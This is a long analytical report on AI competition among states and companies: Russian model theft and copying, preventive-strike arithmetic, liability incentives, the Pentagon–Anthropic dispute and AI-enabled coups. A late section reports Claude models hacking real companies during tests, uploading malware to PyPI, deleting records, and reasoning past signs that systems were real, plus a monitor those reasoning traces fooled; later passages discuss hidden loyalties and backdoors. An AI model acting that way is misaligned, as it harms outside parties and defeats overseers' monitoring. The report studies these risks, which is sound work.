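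The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the software for a drone's vision system. These are the priorities of a country at war, and Anthropic does not mention any attempt to take the weights of a frontier model. But the group can break into large technology companies. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Midnight Blizzard had broken into the email accounts of some of Microsoft's senior leaders.

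A Russian-speaking criminal gang attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. Anthropic thinks the gang wanted money and reports no link to the Russian government, though a government could buy what such a gang stole.

A stolen model would also go out of date quickly, so Russia would have to keep stealing newer ones. If time horizons continue to double every 3.6 months, a model that matched the best on the day of the theft would have a tenth of the leading model's time horizon a year later.

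Copying is easier because Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Russian developers have built some of the country's leading models on Chinese ones, according to To Vima. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) reports that Russian businesses are rapidly adopting Chinese models, which are cheap and can run on computers inside Russia. The AI that Russia uses may therefore be only a few months behind the frontier, regardless of how far behind its own developers are.

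Nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded model, which addresses Putin's fear of a foreign off switch. But its developers could have hidden a backdoor in it. Vedyakhin wants Russia to have two or three original models, rather than "retrained foreign models", for sensitive uses such as public services and healthcare, according to Reuters' *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners* (2025).

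### Buying from China

China can sell Russia chips, but it does not have enough for its own companies. In May 2026 Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said he hoped to run the bank's GigaChat model on Chinese chips. Reuters noted that Sberbank was competing with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba for Huawei's best chips. By November talks about the chips had produced nothing, according to a source who knew about them.

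To Vima's figures suggest that China has replaced little of the supply Russia lost. China and Hong Kong's share of Russia's imported AI chips and related parts rose from 22% in 2021 to 92% in 2024. But if total imports fell by 84% over the same period, deliveries from China and Hong Kong fell by about a third. These figures would not include smuggled chips.

Anthropic found one network evading trade controls on other goods. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for intermediaries in China and Hong Kong who could supply European products, and to write emails that hid who would receive the products. The goods included magnetic sensors and oxygen equipment for aircrews, probably for Russian government and defence customers. In briefings to the bureau's director, the manager openly described the purpose as evading European controls. This kind of misuse is hard to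 detect because Claude was doing routine purchasing work and each request looked harmless by itself.

Buying from an ally also creates a new dependence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Chinese developers secretly passed customer requests to Claude, and one request exposed working login details tied to a Russian defence agency to Anthropic, an American company.

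### Weapons that need no frontier model

A small model on a cheap drone can be useful in a war. Anthropic describes a Russia-based team that used Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones. A small language model on board would decide whether to attack, watch or return, and could choose a person as a target and detonate without human approval. The team trained its image recognition on combat footage from Ukraine and tested some of the software on real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that anyone used the swarm in combat.

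Anthropic judged that the developers were probably a small group of freelancers, not a Russian state entity. It could not verify the developers' claim that they had money from the Defence Ministry and two other Russian funding bodies. Funding alone would not make the project an act of the state, but orders from the ministry would.

A swarm like this is far from able to kill millions of people, but Russia does not need to catch up with American developers to remove humans from decisions to kill.

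### Disruption, nuclear weapons and treaties

Ukraine has shown how a country can disrupt a stronger enemy's AI. In October 2026 its drones hit Sberbank and Yandex data centres that held about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity. The companies restored most services within weeks, but full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times.

Russia would find it much harder to do this to the United States, which has many more data centres and could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks or sabotage of power supplies would be easier to deny. Some strategists propose threatening such sabotage to deter any state from seeking a decisive lead. There is no public evidence that Russia has tried to sabotage an American developer in this way.

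Nuclear weapons make catching up in AI less urgent for Russia, since no enemy could safely use an AI advantage to invade while Russia could still retaliate. If AI threatened its ability to retaliate, Russia would probably respond as it did to American missile defences. In 2018 Putin announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, both designed to get past those defences. More weapons of this kind, or more automatic ways of launching them, would increase the risk of an accidental nuclear war even if Russia had no advanced AI.

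An international limit on frontier training would hinder Russia very little and slow its rivals. Limits on autonomous weapons would hinder it more, because it is fighting a war with drones. In December 2024, Russia, Belarus and North Korea were the only countries to vote against a United Nations resolution on such weapons. According to the state broadcaster RT (2026), Putin also insists that Russia must control the safety of its own models, which would leave little room for foreign inspectors.

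For now, Russia is focusing on selling AI abroad. In June 2026 Vedyakhin offered to help poorer countries build their own models. He told Reuters that these would at first be slower and less clever than American or Chinese ones, but would "align with your values".

### The argument for striking first

Katzke and Futerman warn that Russia or China might attack American data centres. They rely on an old argument for preventive war, that a state expecting to be defenceless later may prefer to fight while it still can. The argument applies only if the rival is about to gain an advantage that even nuclear weapons cannot offset, would probably use it, and cannot convincingly promise not to. The lagging state must also learn of the project in time and have a fair chance of stopping it.

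A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. Let q be the probability that the rival will gain a decisive advantage and use it, and let L be the loss if it does. An attack costs C, including retaliation, and prevents the loss with probability r. Waiting costs qL on average, while attacking costs C + (1 − r)qL. Attacking is better when

q > C/(rL).

Suppose that open war would be half as bad as defeat by a superintelligence and had a 60% chance of preventing that defeat. The lagging state should attack only if it thought defeat at least 83% likely. If retaliation would be as bad as defeat, attacking would never be worthwhile. But secret sabotage that was a twentieth as bad as defeat and had a 30% chance of preventing it would be worthwhile if defeat were more than about 17% likely. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a frightened government would turn to sabotage long before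 missiles. Sabotage could still lead to war if the victim discovered it.

A lagging state might never make this calculation, because it might not notice the lead or might not believe it was decisive. Developers keep their best models inside the company, where outsiders can hardly measure them. Sberbank says Russia is months behind, while a former Russian technology executive quoted in To Vima says it is years behind. Putin may doubt that any model could be decisive, if RBC's account of his speech is right.

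A state that knows its rival is ahead does not always attack. Soviet spies told Stalin about the American atomic bomb, and he responded by stealing designs and building his own. But a government can fear an attack that nobody is planning, as the Soviet Union did in the early 1980s, when its intelligence officers searched Western capitals for signs of a surprise nuclear strike. A state that cannot tell how advanced its rival's AI is could make a similar mistake and act against a lead that does not exist.

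### North Korea and Iran

North Korea has nuclear weapons and very little computing power, but it is exceptionally good at theft. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. That August, Anthropic reported that North Koreans were using Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false names. They mainly want to earn money for their government, but one who got a job at an AI company could also steal model weights. North Korea may be more likely than Russia to strike early. Under a 2022 law, it will launch nuclear weapons automatically if an attack endangers its command system, so a cyberattack on that system could trigger a launch even if the attacker only wanted information.

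Iran has no known nuclear weapons, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, an example of strong states striking early against a weaker one. Iran can also attack its enemies through its hackers and the militias it sponsors. Anthropic reports that one Iran-linked user had Claude help profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, and that another used public information to recommend American naval targets. The second user also worked on a surveillance system for use inside Iran. Kiselev's account of Iran's technology industry suggests that the country will struggle to build much more technology of its own. Sanctions helped Iranian companies create local versions of Amazon and Uber in the 2010s, but members of the elite then seized the businesses, and many founders gave up.

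### What they would lose

An engineered pandemic or an uncontrollable AI system built elsewhere would threaten Russians, Iranians and North Koreans as much as anyone, and they might be less well protected. Anthropic bans Russian and Iranian customers, so power companies and hospitals in those countries cannot openly use its models to find flaws in their software before attackers do. A war between the United States and China would harm all three countries even if no missile hit them. North Korea would probably suffer first, since it borders China and depends on it for nearly all its trade.

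Rulers of states behind the frontier could also lose power without any catastrophe, if a hostile country gained a decisive lead in AI. A ruler who considered this outcome as bad as a catastrophe would gain nothing from a rival's extra care with safety, and might sabotage a careful project as readily as a reckless one.

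## Large technology companies

A large technology company might take too little care to prevent a catastrophe, even though none wants one, because it keeps the profits from AI but would pay for only a small part of the damage if it caused a disaster. Amazon and Google are useful examples because they take part in almost every stage of the AI industry.

### Six roles

| Role | What it lets a company decide | Amazon | Google |
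|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A model's abilities and safeguards | Nova and Ergo models | Gemini models |
| Cloud provider | Who can rent its computers | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Google Cloud |
| Chip designer | Who gets its chips | Trainium | Tensor Processing Units |
| Investor | Which other developers get its money | Part-owner of Anthropic | Part-owner of Anthropic |
| Distributor of open weights | Whether to publish a model it can never recall | Ergo | Gemma models |
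| Military supplier | What it sells to armed forces | Cloud computing and AI | Cloud computing and AI |

Technology companies can prevent harm in different ways depending on their role. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests. A cloud provider can't do this for its customers' models, but it can close the account of a customer who is training one recklessly. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't retrain the copies other people hold or cut off their access to them.

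In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for up to $9 billion of cloud computing work. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, a news report from the 2026 Iran war.

Amazon and Google both compete with Anthropic and own part of it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, held an estimated 14% in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That month Google agreed to invest another $10 billion, with $30 billion more to follow if Anthropic meets performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Amazon had invested about $8 billion by late 2025, and Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* reports a further $10 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The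 Miami Herald cites estimates that Amazon's percentage stake is in the mid-to-high teens, worth $135 billion to $160 billion at a $965 billion valuation of Anthropic.

These stakes give Amazon little formal control. Its accounts for the end of March list $32 billion of non-voting stock and $42.2 billion of notes that can convert into stock, according to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). Amazon has more influence as a supplier of computing capacity. Anthropic has agreed to spend $100 billion on up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and will get another 5 gigawatts from Google, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Amazon has also agreed to supply OpenAI with about 2 gigawatts, starting in 2027, so it earns money from two rival developers while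 building its own models.

Owning part of a rival should make a race slightly safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company that cares only about winning has an enmity of 1. If Google would collect 14% of the gains from an Anthropic victory, its enmity falls to 0.86. With a lead of 0.2, Anthropic could then keep a safety level of 0.23 instead of 0.2 without tempting Google to overtake it.

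Their stakes also give Alphabet and Amazon a reason to oppose anything that lowers Anthropic's value. Fortune reports that nearly half of Alphabet's $62.6 billion profit in the first quarter of 2026 came from marking up its holdings in private companies, mainly Anthropic. Amazon's gain on Anthropic was $16.8 billion, more than half of its pre-tax profit. A law that slowed Anthropic down could therefore reduce both companies' profits even if the law didn't apply to them.

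Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can download the weights or pay to run the model on AWS, where a faster version uses Amazon's own chips. A free model can therefore still earn Amazon money by attracting customers to its computers. In results published by Amazon (2026), Ergo beat every other open-weight model on the company's private tests but trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro on eight of nine public ones. Ergo probably gave attackers little that they could not already download. But Amazon might have released it even if the extra danger had been greater, because other people would have suffered almost all of the harm.

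### The external-cost argument

The case for expecting companies to take too little care has four premises:

1. A company does whatever it expects to be most profitable.
2. Precautions cost it money or time.
3. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.
4. Those people cannot make the company pay for all of it.

If all four are true, a company will take the precautions that pay for themselves but skip some that are worth much more to society than they cost.

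The premise about profit is the easiest to dispute. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident, because both men seem to believe that they are deciding the fate of humanity. But such beliefs can make a leader either more or less careful, and the leader still needs investors, who mostly want a return.

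Some precautions pay for themselves. Customers dislike chatbots that make things up, so developers work hard on that problem without a law requiring it. Trout argues that competition does much less to prevent rare disasters, because a company can't easily win customers by reducing a danger they have never experienced.

The last two premises are hard to deny. A factory's neighbours can sue it for polluting, or even pay it to install a filter. But billions of people cannot negotiate with an AI developer, people not yet born cannot negotiate at all, and after human extinction there would be no courts to hear a lawsuit.

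### A company cannot pay more than it has

Even a perfect legal system would not solve the problem, because a company can lose only what it owns. Lawyers call people or companies judgment-proof if they can't pay everything a court orders them to. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses $30,000, the same amount as if they had caused only $30,000 of damage.

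Let x be the cost of the precautions a company takes, p(x) the resulting probability of an accident, L the harm an accident would cause, and y the company's assets. Society does best when the total cost of precautions and expected harm is as low as possible:

x + p(x)L

A company that cares only about its expected profit, and must pay for any harm it causes, instead minimises

x + p(x)y

whenever y is less than L. It acts as if the harm were only as large as its assets.

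Suppose an AI disaster would do $100 trillion of harm, a little less than a year of the world's economic output, and a safety measure would reduce its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The measure would be worth $100 trillion × 0.001, or $100 billion, to society. A company with $2 trillion in assets would value it at only $2 billion, because the company can lose no more than its assets. If the measure cost $10 billion, society would gain a net $90 billion and the company would lose $8 billion. The company would voluntarily take only precautions whose benefit to society was at least 50 times their cost.

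Investors can have even less at stake, because the law normally protects shareholders from losing more than their shares.

| Who is deciding | Most they could lose | What the measure is worth to them |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $100 trillion | $100 billion |
| Company with $2 trillion in assets | $2 trillion | $2 billion |
| Anthropic's shareholders together | $965 billion | $965 million |
| Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic | $135 billion to $160 billion | $135 million to $160 million |
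| Start-up worth $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 million |

Amazon would have more to lose from an accident with Ergo, its own model, than from an identical accident at Anthropic. Shavell suggests extending liability to other parties that have assets and some control over whoever causes the harm. Courts could in principle make large investors or cloud providers pay, but this would improve safety only if those companies had enough influence over the developer. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so it would have to use its contracts for computing power to influence the company.

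The size of the problem also depends on the legal rule. The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Suppose the measure reduces the probability of disaster from 1% to 0.9%. Under strict liability, it lowers the company's expected liability from $20 billion to $18 billion, a saving of $2 billion. If taking the measure proves that the company was careful enough, a negligence rule lets it avoid the whole $20 billion, so it has good reason to spend $10 billion on the measure.

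This advantage is smaller than it looks, because courts would have to know which precautions were reasonable for a new technology, and companies themselves often don't know. Also, if a disaster destroyed a company's business anyway, the company would gain nothing by winning in court.

### Reputation and survival

Companies could lose customers long before a court ruled against them, but only if customers knew what had happened. Gemini broke into three companies during security tests in May 2026, and the public didn't learn of it until The Wall Street Journal reported it in September, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). A company that values its reputation has reason both to prevent accidents and to keep quiet about them. Developers also share a reputation. Trout compares a possible AI disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island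 nuclear plant, which damaged public trust in the whole nuclear industry. If several companies would share the damage, each has less reason to spend money on preventing it.

An extinction would kill the owners and managers too, but their own lives are a tiny part of what humanity would lose, so self-interest may not make them careful enough. Leaders may also think that stopping would barely help. Suppose a chief executive believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that closing her company would reduce it only to 9.5% because competitors would carry on. She would lose the company and her influence over the technology, and improve her own chance of survival by half a percentage point, so she might well continue. Trout cites a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei of a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, and his company, Anthropic, has kept building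 more powerful models since.

Fear of death does even less to deter executives from risking disasters that most people would survive. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would leave more than 99% of humanity alive, so any one executive could reasonably expect to live through it.

### Insurance and regulation

An insurer that must pay for accidents has reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. But a company has little reason to buy insurance against losses it would never have to pay. In the $100 trillion example, 98% of a full premium would cover harm beyond the company's assets. Shavell therefore considers making insurance compulsory. He warns that this can make companies less careful if insurers cannot tell how careful each one is, because a company then pays the same premium whatever it does and no longer risks its own money.

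No insurer could cover the losses in this example. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, finds that commercial insurers rarely if ever cover one business for more than about $20 billion. Alphabet and Amazon could probably pay that much themselves, but smaller developers might not be able to. US property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to meet unexpected claims, roughly 1% of $100 trillion. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude acts of war and failures of critical infrastructure.

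Trout wants a law requiring the main developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to monitor one another. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying the nuclear industry, where operators are strictly liable up to a limit. Victims would still bear any harm above the limit. The proposal would work best for disasters that cost billions, though the precautions an insurer demanded might also make larger ones less likely.

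A regulator can act before a catastrophe happens, so regulation does not depend on a company being able to pay for the damage. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with $700 billion in sales, about as much as Amazon, the limit is $21 billion. If the law required the $10 billion safety measure and the regulator always caught offenders, the company would comply. If the chance of being caught were one in three, the expected fine would be $7 billion. The measure is worth another $2 billion to the company, so complying would be worth $9 billion in total. That is less than the measure's $10 billion cost, so the company would save money by breaking the law.

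A regulator must also know what to require. Shavell makes this point about safety rules in general, and it matters especially for AI because developers keep discovering dangers their own tests missed.

### Spending, revenue and safety policies

Four companies planned to invest at least $635 billion in 2026, and spending on that scale makes delay expensive. If a company spends $200 billion on computers that will be out of date in five years, the computers lose about $3.3 billion in value every month. A one-month delay that left them idle would cost the company more than the $2 billion the safety measure is worth to it. In practice, the cost would be lower because the company could use most of the computers to run older models.

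Developers that depend on outside investors are under more immediate pressure. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. A company losing this much needs new models to win the customers that will attract investors. Trout argues that the fear of running out of money makes start-ups neglect the risk of rare disasters even more than competition alone would.

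Some companies' safety policies state that their safeguards may depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy said that the company's adoption of safety measures might depend on whether others adopted them. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause and committed the company to pressing the US government for regulation if it used that clause.

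These clauses reflect a real problem, since a company that holds back alone may lose business without making anyone much safer. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one can lower standards for all.

### Models that broke into real companies

In 2026 several developers lost track of where their models were operating. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of information on a target machine in a simulated network. The same outside contractor had built all the tests, which were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

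Claude Mythos 5's actions were the most worrying. It tried to get money for a phone number so it could register an email address, then found a free email service instead. It used the new address to upload a malicious program to PyPI, a public library where most users of the Python programming language get their software. Fifteen systems installed the program, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data and deleted records.

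Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet it could see was simulated. Researchers then reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

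By this report's definitions, these were accidents rather than loss of control, because the models kept to their assigned tasks and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they were doing. The models also ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. But Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed the problem, and one of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the PyPI attack because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

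Google had been one of the few AI developers without a publicly known security testing lapse until it disclosed one, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). CNN had reported in August that a Meta model also hacked another company during testing. The problem therefore extends beyond a single careless company, but these failures do not show that competition caused them, because a developer in no hurry could also have trusted a contractor's faulty test.

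In October METR, which measures time horizons, reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's wishes. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. Capabilities are growing quickly, so this offers limited reassurance. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

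Axios reported in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In internal tests, the models had been hard to contain or control. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees know more about these models than outsiders do, but a news report can't show how common their fears are. Both companies told Axios that they might slow down. Slowing down would be evidence against the bleakest version of the external-cost argument, especially if it cost them a lot of revenue.

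### What the companies could lose

The break-ins have brought legal trouble even though they caused nothing close to a catastrophe. CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had ordered Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over documents. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the European law's exemption for research covers testing, which is when developers most often run models without safeguards.

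Theft of a model's weights could destroy much of its commercial value, so developers have a selfish reason to guard them. But a model loses its lead within months even without a theft, which limits how much the developer can lose. A hostile state or armed group might use the weights to cause harm far greater than the developer's lost sales, so a developer that considered only those sales would spend too little on security.

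Companies can also become targets in a war. On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the Gulf. AWS said that drones had directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, March 2026). The attacks disrupted banking, payments and food delivery. They may have been the first wartime attacks aimed at data centres. The US military did not say whether they had affected its use of AWS.

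In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon has confirmed severe damage in Bahrain, but Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) attributes the damage to the drone strikes in March. In September the company said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, and was still trying to restore two others.

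Amazon can survive the loss of a few data centres because it has many more elsewhere. It is more exposed to a war between major powers, which could threaten its sites in several regions at once and cut off its supply of chips. Its customers can be much more vulnerable. Most Gulf customers moved to other regions using backups or copying data they could still reach, but Amazon could not recover anything customers had kept only in Bahrain.

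## What governments and companies can do to each other

A technology company's own government usually has more power over it than any other government does. It makes the laws the company must follow, regulates or owns its electricity supply, can send police to switch off its computers, and may be one of its biggest customers. Foreign governments can also harm a company, as Iran did when it damaged Amazon's data centres with drones. But companies own most of the world's AI chips and employ most of the people who know how to train a frontier model, so a government that wants the best AI usually has to get it from them.

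### Two systems

In China, the Communist Party has more power than companies do. State-owned companies run almost the whole electricity grid, and a 2017 law requires organisations to help the intelligence services. In 2020, days after Jack Ma criticised regulators, they stopped his financial company, Ant Group, from selling shares to the public. The next year they fined Alibaba, which Ma co-founded, about $2.8 billion. Neither company could expect a court to overrule the Party. But the government needs private companies to build its AI and spread it through the economy, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders.

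American companies can refuse to sell to the government, criticise it in public and sue it. The government also has strong powers, including the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies give priority to defence orders. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make a developer remove restrictions on a model, but it is less clear that the act allows this.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

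American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify and attack a target by itself.

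That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for how much AI could reveal about Americans. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers had not raised these concerns and that no supplier would have a veto over the military.

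On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security and declare it a supply chain risk, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it comply.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The formal designation of 3 March was narrower and excluded Anthropic only from work on national security systems. The next day Emil Michael, the official who had written the Pentagon's risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think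 we are very close here."

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled in Anthropic's favour, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first.

Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests, and cannot change or shut down a model the Pentagon has installed. The ban on the two uses was contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a later version. The judge was not persuaded, partly because the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

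A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law at issue in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system, whereas the law in the California case refers to an "adversary". The majority thought the Pentagon had good reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models had stopped government users from completing tasks, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

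The California record makes these reasons look weaker. It describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The disagreement about the operation seems to have begun with an Anthropic executive's comment to a software supplier. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

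The Pentagon still had a reasonable concern. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested that officials could phone in real time to ask for an exception to its rules, which would be impractical for an officer in the middle of a battle. This was a good reason to buy from another supplier, but not to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

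The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands if the ruling stood, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it would rehear the case. Since 2018 the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases.

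Each side found it hard to do without the other. Anthropic estimated that the ban would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Pentagon needed months to remove Claude, and officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new Mythos model in April, while the government was defending the ban in court. But Anthropic's refusal could not stop the government from getting AI without those restrictions for long if competitors were willing to supply it.

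### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. American forces could still use Claude because of the phase-out.

According to Fox News, the military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war and says humans made the final decisions. Court records show that the Pentagon had Claude at the time, but the claim that Claude helped with targeting comes from the press. Fortune (2026) wrote in March that the military was reportedly using Claude to help process intelligence and targeting data. The press also reported that Claude was running in Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps the military select targets.

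Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although each review could take longer because many people can review targets at once. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would not prevent this use if a person approved each strike, however quickly.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, which is consistent with the court evidence that Anthropic cannot see the military's requests. A developer may therefore be unable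 to find out whether its model contributed to a disaster.

### How AI could help someone seize power

Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic refused to allow, would also be useful to someone trying to take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a few people, or even one, could seize power, including in an established democracy, by using future AI systems that are better than the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

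Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some commanders did not carry out orders to remove members of parliament, who then voted to end it. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials and obeyed only the leader, the leader would no longer need human cooperation.

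Someone involved in training an AI model might also give it a hidden loyalty, making it secretly serve one person while it behaved normally for everyone else. Unlike a simple backdoor, this would need no trigger phrase. In a survey that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 64% of American federal employees used AI at least several times a week, so one model with a hidden loyalty could affect many parts of government. Inspectors can check the training data, test the model's behaviour, study its weights and monitor it in use, but Banerjee and Aarne consider all four defences underdeveloped.

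The third danger is exclusive access to the strongest systems. One AI project could get far ahead of the others, or a few people within a project could use its best model without oversight. Companies already keep their strongest models internal for a time.

Nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind, and the argument depends on AI systems that would reliably carry one out. Developers could train models to refuse, as some soldiers do. But the appeals court counted Claude's ability to refuse government users as a reason to exclude it, so the military may regard that ability as a defect even though it protects against coups. A coup leader would also take a great risk by relying on AI alone, because few people would be left to stop the AI if it turned out to have aims of its own.

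### A president, an executive and a general

In an interview about AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson describes three routes to power (Wiblin, 2025). An elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, and someone could turn an existing army against the government.

A head of state could most easily begin to seize power with AI, because the office already carries legal authority over the army, the police and the civil service. A president could gradually replace officials with AI, and each step might be lawful and even save money. Hidden loyalties would be unnecessary if the systems openly took orders from the president. Courts, legislators and human soldiers currently stand in the way. The danger increases as governments automate more of their work, unless the law requires their AI systems to refuse illegal orders and lets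 someone outside the president's control check that they do.

A company executive can get the best models before anyone else but has no army and no authority over officials. Building a private robot army would take factories, land and a lot of electricity, and the government would probably notice and send troops. Selling the government models that are secretly loyal to the executive would be more practical, since the government would then install them in its own offices and weapons. The company's engineers would have to help or be unaware of the plan, and a company that used AI to do most of its research would have fewer employees who might notice. The models would also have to pass the government's tests. Current models are not capable enough for this plan to work.

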